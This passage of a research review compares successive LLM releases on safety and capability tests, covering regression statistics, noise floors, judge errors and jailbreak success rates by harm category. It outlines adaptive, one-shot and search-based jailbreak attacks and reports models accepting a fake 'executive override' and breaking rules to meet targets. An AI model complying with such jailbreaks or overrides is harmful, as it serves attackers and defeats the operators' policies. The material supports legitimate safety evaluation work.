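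A rerun also allows a statistical test of the flips themselves. Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. Using fewer experts makes a model faster. The researchers compared models before and after such a reduction on 472 harmful requests, at temperature zero, and reran the original models for comparison. They sent the requests plainly and inside jailbreaks that forbade refusals or dictated the opening words of the answer. These are five of the results:

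| Model and form of request | ASR before and after | Newly unsafe / newly safe, fewer experts | Newly unsafe / newly safe, plain rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, plain | 1.3% → 1.3% | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, plain | 7.6% → 7.6% | 14 / 14 | 4 / 5 |
| Moonlight-16B, plain | 37.3% → 32.4% | 15 / 38 | 6 / 12 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, dictated opening | 45.3% → 43.0% | 51 / 62 | 24 / 25 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, refusals forbidden | 46.6% → 65.0% | 101 / 14 | 9 / 11 |

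For Qwen3-30B, going from eight experts to six left the ASR at 1.27%, with one label flipping in each direction, exactly as in the rerun. The one newly unsafe prompt is therefore not evidence of harm. Qwen1.5-MoE's ASR on plain requests didn't change either, but 28 labels did, compared with 9 in the rerun. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested this difference and found it very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00002).

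In the Moonlight and DeepSeek rows, more than twice as many prompts became newly unsafe as in the rerun, even though the ASR fell. The Moonlight counts are small, and DeepSeek's fall in ASR could have been due to chance. But the reduction changed 113 of DeepSeek's labels, while none of the 84 rerun comparisons in the study's main set of models changed the labels of more than 59 prompts (12.5%). The ASR never moved by more than 2.75 points in those comparisons, so a steady average doesn't show that the noise floor is low.

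Two people also labeled answers without knowing which setup had produced them. On Qwen1.5-MoE with refusals forbidden, clearly harmful answers rose by 13.6 points according to the human labels, compared with 18.4 according to the automated judge, which counted many partial answers as harmful. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite under the same jailbreak, the rise was 6.6 points according to the judge but only 2.5 according to the human labels, which was no longer statistically significant. The rerun had used the same judge, so it could not have revealed this problem.

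### Whether most flips are noise

A developer shown a list of newly unsafe prompts could reply that most are probably noise. The best support for this reply comes from *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), which tested three small models on the same prompts alone and in batches (groups of requests that a server processes together). Automated scoring found that 0.51% of the safety labels changed. A reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 (27%) to be genuine changes in behavior. The other 46 were scoring errors, such as cases where a model had refused in different words. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, though it rests on one person's reading.

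The weights never changed in this experiment, however. The 17 genuine flips were real differences in the models' answers, but the batch caused them, so they too would be false flips in a comparison of two versions. Kadadekar confirmed the cause by rerunning 55 candidates. Standard serving software produced 22 label changes, and a setting that keeps the arithmetic the same for every batch size produced none. The study therefore measures the noise floor. It can't show what share of flips is noise after an update that does change the model, so a developer can't use the 27% to discount a list of regressions.

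*SafeStart* shows how much that share can vary. For Qwen3-30B, the rerun had as many newly unsafe prompts as the reduced model. For Qwen1.5-MoE, it had about 29% as many on plain requests and 9% as many with refusals forbidden. The objection is therefore right for Qwen3-30B but wrong for Qwen1.5-MoE with refusals forbidden. To judge the objection for a particular update, a reviewer needs the number of flips between runs of the old version in the same setup, preferably from several reruns because the number varies.

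The reviewer also needs to know how much of the noise comes from the judge. Grading the saved answers again shows how often the judge gives the same answer a different label, but human labels are needed to find errors it makes consistently. People should read both models' answers wherever the label changed, since the old label may be the wrong one. They should also read a sample of the pairs where the label stayed the same, because a judge that misses an unsafe answer can hide a regression.

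These counts estimate how many of the flips are real but don't show which ones. If 14 prompts are newly unsafe after the update and 4 are in a rerun, noise would explain about four of the 14 and leave about ten, but any of the 14 could be due to noise. To identify the real flips, the reviewer has to run each prompt many more times on both versions. If the old version gives no unsafe answers in 20 tries and the new version gives five in 20, the difference just reaches the usual 5% threshold for significance (p = 0.047 on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts). Among 14 prompts, one might reach that threshold by chance. The 20 tries should not include the original answer from each version, because the reviewer selected the prompt based on those answers.

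If the provider has retired the old version, a reviewer with saved answers can still check the judge but can no longer measure how much the old model's answers varied.

### Real changes that one run misses

Noise can also hide a regression. Suppose an update raises the chance of an unsafe answer to one prompt from 1% to 10%. A single run of each version will show the prompt as newly unsafe only about 10% of the time (0.99 × 0.10). If the update does this to 30 prompts in a suite, about three will appear newly unsafe, too few to stand out from a noise floor of 48. Yet if users send one of those prompts 1,000 times a week, they will receive about 100 unsafe answers instead of 10.

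In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show that testing a single answer per prompt can miss unsafe behavior. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak, and none of three grading methods found an unsafe answer in their baseline test. When they asked for 100 answers to each request, at the default temperature of a common program for running models, a language-model judge found unsafe answers to half of the requests. A cruder method, which counts any answer without a refusal phrase as unsafe, gave 100%, but some of the answers were incoherent or off topic. Judging errors also accumulate over that many answers. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers will flag at least one of 100 answers for 63% of the prompts that a model always handles safely.

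Collecting more answers per prompt isn't enough unless the tester also chooses a suitable way to combine them. In the earlier example, where the model answers unsafely 5% of the time on every prompt, suppose each version now gives five answers per prompt. If one unsafe answer fails a prompt, the number of prompts wrongly counted as newly unsafe rises from 48 to about 175. If a prompt fails only when most of its answers are unsafe, that number falls to about one, but a prompt whose risk has risen from 5% to 30% will still pass 84% of the time.

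Larsen's advice on sample sizes has the same limitation. For Llama 3.1, one answer matched the majority label of all 20 answers on 92.5% of requests, and ten answers matched it on 97.8%. But a request that draws an unsafe answer three times in 20 has a safe majority label, so a test could match the majority label every time and still miss that risk. Comparing each version's share of unsafe answers on each prompt keeps the information that both rules discard, although measuring a small share precisely takes many answers.

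## Item-by-item studies of successive releases on capability tests

The most detailed comparisons of successive releases measure whether answers are correct rather than safe, but safety tests calculate averages the same way. Some researchers also asked every question many times, which removes much of the noise found in single runs.

### Three GPT releases, 50 answers to each question

Xu and Wu compared three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 900 questions: 500 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from the hard part of Omni-MATH, and 300 prompts from IFBench, which checks whether an answer follows exact instructions. Each model answered each question 50 times, and the requests for a given question differed only in the model's name.

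Xu and Wu counted a question as reliably worse if its rate of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant under Fisher's exact test. Among hundreds of questions, some will pass a 5% test by luck, so they applied a standard correction that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged questions. On IFBench, for the update from 5.4 to 5.5, the correction lowers the p-value threshold from 0.05 to about 0.01. A prompt that fell from 45 correct answers out of 50 to 30 would count as reliably worse (p = 0.001), but one that fell from 45 to 35 would be classed as inconclusive (p = 0.02). Xu and Wu call a question practically equivalent if the 95% confidence interval for its change lies entirely within 20 points of zero.

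They also tested the procedure on data without any real change. For each question, they pooled the 100 answers from the two versions, randomly split them into two groups of 50, and classified the question again. They did this 1,000 times, and in at least 95% of the shuffles no question counted as changed. When many questions really have changed, the correction still allows about one in twenty flagged questions to be a false alarm, so a few of the changes below are probably not real.

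| Update | Test | Change in average (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 → 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 → 5.5 | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 → 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 → Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 5.5 → Sol | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.5 → Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| 5.4 → Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
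| 5.4 → Sol | Omni-MATH | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 → Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Every row has questions in both of the last two columns. In the six rows where the average rose, the new version was reliably worse on 4.4% to 8.3% of the questions. The largest gain was 7.3 points on Omni-MATH, where the new version was reliably worse on 6 of 100 problems. On IFBench, the average rose by 1.9 points while the new version did reliably worse on 25 of 300 prompts.

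Some failures also appear to have come back in the Omni-MATH rows. Sol was reliably worse than GPT-5.5 on 15 problems but reliably worse than GPT-5.4 on only 5, so on at least ten of the 15 it was not reliably worse than GPT-5.4. Most likely, GPT-5.5 had improved on many of these problems and Sol lost the improvement, which would make them reintroduced failures in the strict sense. However, Xu and Wu do not track individual problems across all three releases, and some of the ten may be inconclusive cases.

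The IFBench result depends on how strictly answers are graded. The official checker has a strict reading, which grades the answer as it stands, and a loose one, which first cleans up superficial formatting. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the score fell by 3.9 points on the strict reading and by 0.04 on the loose one. From GPT-5.4 directly to Sol, it fell by 2.0 points on the strict reading but rose by about 0.7 on the loose one. The strict loss would affect a company whose software reads the model's output automatically, but a person reading the same answers might not notice it. Xu and Wu classified individual prompts only on the strict reading, so the number that got worse on the loose reading is unknown and may not be small, even though the average hardly moved.

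These percentages come from tests that Xu and Wu chose because the results had room to change. They tried eleven tests and kept only those where, on at least 35% of sampled questions, at least one model answered correctly between 10% and 90% of the time. Only 7% of the sampled questions in MMLU-Pro, a widely used knowledge test, met that criterion. On an ordinary mix of questions, a smaller share would probably change.

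Xu and Wu also drew one of the 50 answers at random for each model and question, to see what a single run would have shown. Across the nine comparisons, 175 questions flipped from correct to wrong. In the full data, 87 of these were reliably worse, 54 were inconclusive, 26 were practically equivalent, and 8 had improved. The single run also missed 115 of the 202 reliable losses. A developer therefore could not safely dismiss such a list of flips as noise or rely on it to find most of the real losses.

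### Smaller models and the reliable change index

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) applied a method from clinical psychology to two updates of small open models, from Llama 3 to 3.1 and from Qwen 2.5 to 3. Each version answered each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions on physics, law, psychology and economics ten times. The average score rose by 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 points for Qwen.

Psychologists use the reliable change index to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than the questionnaire's imprecision could explain. Cacioli treated each test question as a patient, with its share of correct answers as the score, and calculated the index as follows.

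1. Split each version's ten answers into two random halves, many times over, and measure how closely the halves agree across all questions. This gives a reliability r between 0 and 1.
2. Multiply the standard deviation of the scores by √(1 − r) to get the typical error of one score. It was 0.058 for Llama 3 and 0.062 for Llama 3.1.
3. Combine the two errors: √(0.058² + 0.062²) = 0.085.
4. Divide each question's change in score by this figure. Above 1.96 the question is reliably better, and below −1.96 it is reliably worse.

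By this measure, Llama 3.1 was reliably worse than its predecessor on 10.3% of the questions and reliably better on 11.0%. Qwen 3 was worse on 12.7% and better on 15.3%.

The index is weaker evidence than Xu and Wu's procedure because it applies one margin of error to every question. Both Llama versions got 52% of the questions always right or always wrong, and for Qwen the share was 67%. Answers to such questions hardly vary, so they lower the estimated error for all the others. For Llama, a change of two answers in ten counts as reliable. But if an unchanged model gets a question right half the time, the number of correct answers in two sets of ten will differ by two or more about 50% of the time. Cacioli calls the index an approximation and reports finding even more change with separate margins for easy and hard questions.

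The size of the changes is more convincing. Among the questions Cacioli classed as changed, 71% for Llama and 84% for Qwen shifted by at least four answers in ten. An unchanged question would shift that much at most about 12% of the time. Half of Qwen's changed questions shifted by at least nine answers in ten.

Cacioli also compared the counts with shuffled data. Qwen had 254 reliably worse questions, fewer than the 299 that shuffling could produce, and Cacioli accepts that this count could be due to chance. For Llama, the paper gives 270 worse questions against a limit of 229, but 10.3% of 2,000 is 206, which is below the limit. Both limits match what coin tosses would give, with one toss per changed question (560 for Qwen and 426 for Llama). This match suggests that the shuffling swapped each question's two sets of answers as whole blocks. If so, it tested whether losses outnumbered gains,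 much as McNemar's test does, and could not show whether individual losses were real.

Some of the losses also reflect each question's starting score. A question that the old version almost always got right has little room to improve, and one that it almost always got wrong has little room to get worse. Cacioli set aside the questions that both Llama versions always got right or always got wrong. Of the rest, 187 started with a score of at least 80%, and 105 of these got reliably worse while none got better. At the bottom of the range, 163 questions got better and none got worse. The exclusion exaggerates this pattern, because a question that Llama 3 always got right stayed in the analysis only if Llama 3.1 got it wrong at least once. But regression toward the middle would affect every subject alike, whereas Llama lost ground in physics and Qwen in law, and each gained in the other three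 subjects.

For the Llama update, Cacioli compared the index with single answers at temperature zero. The single answers flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of these (25%) were not reliable changes by the index. They also missed 179 of the 425 changes (42%) that the index found. The paper's abstract describes the 25% as a share of unchanged questions, but only about 5% of unchanged questions were flagged. These figures measure disagreement between two imperfect methods, since the index makes mistakes on questions in the middle of the range. Xu and Wu's single-run comparison, which bases each judgment on 50 answers, is a better guide to how much one run misses.

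### When the runs took place

Repeated answers measure the noise within one period of testing, but a model's behavior may also drift between periods. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave models 30 mechanics problems that they had made impossible, for example by specifying a load beyond the point of collapse. They counted how many problems each model rejected instead of reporting as solved. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23 and its predecessor Opus 4.8 rejected 7. Two more runs of Opus 5 supported the improvement, with 26 and 29 rejections. In a new round about a day later, the gap narrowed to three, with Opus 5 rejecting 12 and Opus 4.8 rejecting 9.

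The prompts, the reported model name and the software were the same in both rounds. Yang and Wang cannot tell whether Anthropic had changed the model it was serving or whether Opus 5 varies more than three runs had shown. The number of valid problems Opus 5 solved barely changed, from 29 of 30 to 28. The result covers one model and 30 problems, but rejecting a request is closer to what safety tests measure than solving a problem is.

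Xu and Wu tested their three models one after another between 30 July and 13 August 2026, so a change in OpenAI's service during those two weeks would look like a difference between versions. Shuffling the answers can't reveal this, because the method attributes any difference between the two sets to the update.

The same doubt applies to Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, which covers work closer to everyday business use. Toloka, which runs its own ranking of AI models, gave GPT-5.5 and two variants of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, 711 tasks from fields such as airlines and logistics. The models had to read a company's policy and update its records, and a run succeeded only if the final database exactly matched an expert's version. Each model attempted each task five times. Toloka tested GPT-5.5 in April and May and GPT-5.6 in July, and says it cannot rule out hidden changes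 in the service.

Here the averages fell, by about 4 points for Sol and by 7 to 9 for Terra, depending on how much reasoning the tester allowed. On public tests of similar skills, Sol beat GPT-5.5 in seven of eight cases, so an operator who relied on them would have expected an improvement. Toloka then looked for tasks on which one version succeeded in at least four of five attempts and the other in at most one. Across four comparisons, it found 123 strong regressions and 30 strong fixes. Noise alone would produce about equal numbers of regressions and fixes, so it could explain at most about 30 of the regressions.

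In many of these failures, the model broke a rule it had read. In one task, the policy made a $35 fee non-refundable, and the model correctly calculated a refund of $662 but then paid $697. In another, a model reported a workplace injury to the right people but then closed the case, which the policy required to stay open. In one of the fixes, GPT-5.6 refused an "executive override" that GPT-5.5 had accepted against the rules. These results show that an update can change whether a model obeys a restriction in a particular case, although the tasks did not test harmful requests.

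### Whether anyone can predict the flips

Asking every question 50 times is expensive, so a cheap warning sign would be useful. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for one in five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used six tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, and took one answer per question at temperature zero. (MUSCLE, a training method, tries to prevent such flips; Sheng and Lu only tried to detect them.)

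Their flip rate is the share of questions the old version got right that the new version got wrong. On MMLU-Pro, these rates ranged from 25% to 29%, even for the update from Gemma 1.1 to 2, which raised accuracy by 14 points. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the same update raised accuracy by 36 points, but the new version got 32 of the 657 questions that the old version had answered correctly wrong, or 5%.

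Some flips on multiple-choice tests are lost lucky guesses. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) gives a formula for their expected share. With k options and accuracies a(old) and a(new), it is

(1 − a(old))/(k − 1) × (1 − a(new))

The first factor estimates how often the old version guessed right, and the second how often the new version is wrong. The formula assumes that the two versions guess independently. GPQA has 448 hard science questions with four options each. Qwen 2.5 scored about 33% on it and Qwen 3 about 37%, so the formula predicts 63 flips by chance. Sheng and Lu observed 61. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, the formula predicts about 110 of the 365 observed flips. The GPQA flips are therefore no evidence that the update removed any knowledge, but most of the MMLU-Pro flips need another explanation.

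Sheng and Lu tested two kinds of warning sign. One is confidence, the probability a model assigns to its own answer. The other is a comparison between versions, such as how much more probability the new model assigns to its answer than the old model does. They scored each sign by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen flip above a randomly chosen question that did not flip, so 0.5 is no better than chance. They then checked whether adding a comparison between versions improved on the new model's confidence alone.

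Confidence worked best on MMLU-Pro, where it scored between 0.82 and 0.85 on questions that the old version was known to have answered correctly. The score dropped to between 0.59 and 0.63 when Sheng and Lu included the questions that the old version had got wrong. Comparing the versions helped more often on hard mathematics and programming, though not for every update, and combining several comparisons rarely beat the best single one. The old version's low confidence also did not reliably predict flips, particularly in programming, so flips are not limited to questions on which the old version was already unsure.

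Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In the best case, the Gemma update on a programming test, this repaired 5 of the 17 flips (29%) and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, but they had picked the warning sign after seeing the results. In two other trials, accuracy stayed level or fell slightly, because the old model also got some questions wrong that the new one had right. A reviewer has no dependable shortcut and still has to run the old questions on the new version. Many of the warning signs also require access to a model's internal probabilities, which customers of a closed model usually lack.

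### What carries over to safety

The central finding, that releases bring losses along with gains, should carry over to safety tests because it does not depend on the subject of the questions. Safety tests also need repeated answers to each question. The size of the effect may differ.

Capability tests leave more room for losses than safety suites, which often have failure rates near zero. The models in Xu and Wu's study were right between 46% and 67% of the time, so many answers could change in either direction. In its GPT-5 report, OpenAI describes its recent models as close to perfect on its standard set of disallowed requests and says the set no longer gives a useful signal of small changes. Xu and Wu's screening would have excluded such a set. With so few failures in total, new failures could not make up 8.3% of its items, as they did on IFBench.

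Testers respond to this by collecting harder prompts, and the way they choose them can bias the comparison. OpenAI built the harder set it used for GPT-5.5 Instant around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. If the old version failed most of the prompts in a suite, few of them can become newly unsafe. Cacioli similarly found 163 improvements and no losses on questions that started at the bottom of the range. The new version will also tend to look safer on such a suite, partly because some of the old version's failures were bad luck. A suite meant to find regressions needs plenty of prompts that the old version answered safely, including ones that now seem too easy to be worth testing.

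The thresholds would also have to change. Suppose a prompt drew no unsafe answers in 50 tries from the old version and four in 50 from the new one. Under Xu and Wu's rules, the two versions would count as practically equivalent on that prompt, because the interval around an 8-point change stays within 20 points. That is reasonable for an olympiad problem, where a model that is right slightly less often is still nearly as useful. But a user who wants help with a weapon and can ask repeatedly needs only one unsafe answer. Nguyen and colleagues argue that safety guarantees should therefore count the cumulative chance of failure over repeated use. If each try independently has an 8% chance of failure, the cumulative chance passes 50% on the ninth try.

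## Independent safety tests of successive releases

Several independent groups have each run the same safety test on successive releases of a model family. They found that some updates made models less safe overall, while others made them safer overall but less safe in one category of harm. The groups rarely published results for individual prompts, so most of this evidence is no more detailed than category scores.

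### Safer overall, less safe in one category

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers three Anthropic releases, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) began with 7,826 "intents", short statements of something harmful that a user might want, in ten categories. An attacker model without safety training turned each intent into prompts for the three releases.

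Franco ran two kinds of attack in full on all three models. In the adaptive attack, the attacker model makes new attempts based on the target's replies. In the one-shot attack, it rewrites the request once to make it more persuasive. A scoring model flagged apparent successes, and Franco counted a flagged attempt as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, classified the answer as harmful.

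| Attack and category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks, all categories | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Adaptive, all categories | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot, all categories | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive, information and politics | 5.4% | 7.3% | 9.7% |
| One-shot, information and politics | 1.5% | 0.4% | 4.7% |
| Adaptive, child safety | 18.6% | 10.2% | 5.5% |
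| One-shot, child safety | 2.9% | 0.1% | 4.6% |

Failures in 15,652 attempts fell from 902 for Opus 4.8 to 426 for Fable 5. Nearly three quarters of the improvement came from cybersecurity, economic crime and child safety. But under the adaptive attack, failures on information and politics rose from 29 to 39, out of about 534 intents. In the misinformation subcategory, Fable 5 failed 21.7% of attempts, the highest rate of the three models. Failures on information and politics under the one-shot attack fell from 8 to 2, so the category total rose only from 37 to 41.

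Fable 5's ten extra failures could be noise, but Franco did not publish the paired labels needed to check. McNemar's test gives p = 0.002 if Fable 5 failed on the same 29 intents as Opus 4.8 plus ten more, and p of about 0.27 if the two models failed on entirely different intents. Franco reports that the models' weak points barely overlap, which makes the higher figure more plausible.

A third attack, which also revises its prompts after each refusal, produced a larger decline. Franco ran it on only part of the list, but judging by the counts, both models were tested on all of the roughly 990 intents about ethical and social harms, such as hate speech and discrimination. Failures on these intents rose from 63 to 91. Even if the two models failed on entirely different intents, p would be about 0.03. This is modest evidence, because the three attacks allow 25 such comparisons by category, and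 one could easily reach 0.03 by chance.

Fable 5's advantage also came partly from not replying. Opus 4.8 returned some reply to 91.0% of attempts, while Fable 5 did so for only 56.1%. Among the attempts that drew a reply, the adaptive attack succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 9.7% on Fable 5. Franco concludes that most of the gap under this attack reflects how often Fable 5 declined to engage. However, the two models replied to different attempts, so these rates are not directly comparable. An empty reply to a harmful request is also a safe outcome, though Franco did not test for over-refusals. Under the one-shot attack, Fable 5 did better even among answered attempts, with an attack success rate of 0.7% compared with 3.1% for Opus 4.8.

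Google's Gemma models changed much more in one category, though the evidence is weaker. Subhadip Mitra's *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* used a search program that repeatedly varied 400 standard harmful requests and kept the best attack it found for each combination of approach, disguise and category of harm. The ASR is the share of these kept attacks that worked. The search was run three times per model, and the average ASR was 19.0% for Gemma 2 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. For misinformation it rose from 16.7% to 52.8%, while for cybercrime it fell from 47.2% to 1.9%. Roughly two thirds of the attacks that worked on Gemma 4 concerned misinformation, compared with about an eighth on Gemma 2.

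Three searches per model are too few to make these averages precise. The rates ranged from 9.7% to 30.6% for Gemma 2 and from 7.5% to 14.8% for Gemma 4, so the ranges overlap. Even without overlap, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Six results can form two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of those put the three highest results together, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/20, or 0.10. The first version of the study reported two p-values near 0.03, which Mitra traced to a software error and withdrew. The misinformation rate for Gemma 4 had a standard deviation of 31 points, so one of its three searches may have done little better than the average search against Gemma 2.

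The grading is uncertain too. A small model judged every answer, and Mitra then had a larger one regrade 52 of them. The larger judge agreed with 34 of the small judge's 46 "harmful" labels, including six of nine on misinformation. Kappa for these labels was only 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It was low partly because Mitra had selected answers with high scores, and two judges will often agree by chance when nearly every label is "harmful".

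The second version of the study, from November 2026, no longer counts harmless answers as successes. The correction cut Gemma 2's rate from 45.5% to 19.0% and Gemma 4's from 33.9% to 12.3%, but the order of the four generations stayed the same.

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave the same 726 adversarial prompts to four models and later to the models' successors. Twenty-six testers wrote the prompts in pairs, with one prompt using only text and the other making an equivalent request with an image. Human annotators rated the harmfulness of each answer on a five-point scale without knowing which model had written it.

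| Update | ASR, text only | ASR, with image | ASR overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 30% → 26% | 9% → 27% | 19% → 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 12% → 20% | 5% → 19% | 9% → 19% |
| Pixtral 12B → Large | 63% → 60% | 61% → 50% | 62% → 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Omni | 31% → 33% | 47% → 35% | 39% → 34% |

These figures come from the study's appendix. The main text gives different rates for the older models, such as 4% for GPT-4o on text, but the changes it reports match those in the appendix.

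The Qwen update lowered the overall rate by five points but raised the text-only rate by two. Two points on 363 prompts is about seven prompts, which could be noise. The GPT update's overall rate rose because of the image prompts, but an operator whose product accepts only text would have seen a small improvement.

Seventeen people rated the older models' answers and twelve rated the newer models' answers, so a difference in strictness between the groups could look like a change in the models. But a stricter second group would raise the rates for all four new models, and two of them fell. The finding that the rates moved in opposite directions is therefore more reliable than the size of any single change.

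### Less safe overall

The attack success rate in Franco's test tripled from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, making the newest model worse than Opus 4.8 too. Most of the increase came from the one-shot attack, for which failures rose from 33 to 597. Anthropic's test through the API also showed a decline between these two versions, though a smaller one.

Child safety was an exception only under the adaptive attack, where failures fell from 76 to 41. Under the one-shot attack, they rose from 1 to 34. Franco cites the drop as evidence that targeted repairs work, but the total across both attacks was 77 before the update and 75 after it.

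Another weakness of the comparison is that Franco used one model to attack Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a newer one to attack Fable 5.1 some months later. A better attacker would make any target look weaker. Franco argues that it should strengthen the one-shot and adaptive attacks about equally, but among answered attempts the one-shot rate rose about fourteenfold and the adaptive rate by only a quarter. A better attacker also should not have caused the drop in child-safety failures.

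Neither argument is conclusive. A one-shot attack depends entirely on the quality of its single prompt, while an adaptive attack can make up for a weak prompt with more tries, so an attacker that writes better might help the one-shot attack far more. Child-safety failures fell only under the adaptive attack, and Franco also replaced the scoring model for that attack on Fable 5.1. The scoring model guides the search and selects which answers the judges see, so one that missed more harmful answers would make the target look safer. Testing Fable 5 with the newer attacker would show how much of the rise comes from the change in target model, but Franco has not done so and claims only the direction of the change.

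The ranking of the versions also depends on how many of the five judges must agree that an answer is harmful. The judges differ widely in strictness. Gemini 3.8 Flash classified 20.0% of the flagged answers as harmful, while GPT-6 Astra Pro classified 66.5% that way. Franco therefore recalculated the rates for every threshold.

| Model | Any judge | At least two | At least three | At least four | All five |
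|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39% | 9.91% | 8.68% | 5.76% | 1.37% |
| Fable 5 | 4.45% | 4.13% | 3.53% | 2.72% | 0.82% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91% | 9.75% | 9.35% | 8.19% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 is the safest model at every threshold, so safety improves from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 and declines from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 whichever threshold is used. For an operator that moved directly from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1, the result depends on the threshold. Fable 5.1 is slightly safer than Opus 4.8 at the loosest threshold, but its failure rate is three times as high at the strictest.

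The rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 also appeared in a simpler test, in which Mitra sent the 400 original requests to each model once, without any search. The ASR was 5.2% for Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, 11.3% for Gemma 3 and 4.6% for Gemma 4. These fixed requests show both the rise and the fall, although Mitra writes that static benchmarks would miss them entirely. The increase from 5.2% to 11.3% means that at least about 24 of the 400 requests were regressions, with Gemma 2's response labeled safe and Gemma 3's labeled unsafe.

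Li and colleagues also compared nine pairs of old and new models on their 40 scenarios about breaking rules to meet a target. Each rate below is the share of runs that counted as violations, based on the median score from four judge models.

| Update | Old rate | New rate | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 → 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 (+11.3 to +34.8) |
| GPT-5.1 → 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 (+4.9 to +26.2) |
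| Qwen small, 3 → 3.6 | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to +21.2) |
| Kimi K2, 0905 → 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to +15.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
| GLM 4.6 → 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to +9.3) |
| MiniMax M2 → M2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to +1.8) |
| Qwen large, 3 → 3.6 | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to +9.6) |
| Gemini Pro 3.0 → 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to +2.3) |

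The rate fell in five pairs and rose in four. Li and colleagues calculated the intervals by randomly drawing 40 scenarios from their list with replacement, recalculating each difference, and repeating this 10,000 times. Only the intervals for Grok and GPT exclude zero, and both changes are increases. The intervals for all five decreases include zero, although mean severity fell for GLM, MiniMax and Gemini by more than the choice of scenarios would explain. The intervals don't account for random variation in the models' answers, because each model attempted each version of a scenario only once.

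GPT-5.5 was one of the four judges, but Li and colleagues left out its verdicts on its own runs. Including them would lower its violation rate from 21.2% to 17.5%, still nearly three times the rate for GPT-5.1.

In the study by Ford and colleagues, the GPT and Claude updates raised the overall attack success rate (ASR) by 8 and 10 points, respectively. Both new models refused outright less often than their predecessors, and Claude remained the safest of the four families. Refusals received the lowest harm rating, so answering more requests can only worsen a model's score on this scale, even when most of the new answers are harmless.

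### Evidence that safety is stable or improving

Other comparisons found improvement or almost no change. *JailMeter* (2026) reports tests of 11 attack methods on four Llama and eight GPT models, counting an attack as successful only if the answer fulfilled the harmful request. Newer models generally resisted better, especially within one family. Because the methods were already public, developers could have trained the newer models against them, so the result is better evidence about known attacks than about new ones.

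*It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) measures how often models try to talk a user into something harmful. Google replaced the model behind its Gemini 2.5 Pro API twice during the research, so the researchers could compare versions from March, May and June 2025. The June version made such attempts about 50 percentage points less often on two of the gravest topics, one of them physical violence, but across the clearly harmful topics, the rates of attempts and refusals fluctuated between versions. These results, too, cover topics rather than single prompts.

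*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found stable behavior within model families on ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, over-refusals rose from 6.6% to 8.6%, while harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%, so the update can have introduced failures on at most 0.12% of the prompts. The researchers infer that one release is a reasonable guide to others with the same kind of post-training. Franco, however, warns operators not to carry an assessment over from one release to the next. The two results are compatible, because a model can handle plain requests about one subject equally well in every version and still vary under attack.

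A coarse measure can also hide differences. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports how many "universal" jailbreaks testers found, meaning attacks that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. They found none for Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, or the newer Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An attack's success rate could rise from 10% to 70% without changing this count. Franco's test, which counts every success, found twice as many failures in Opus 4.8 as in Fable 5.

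### Results for single prompts

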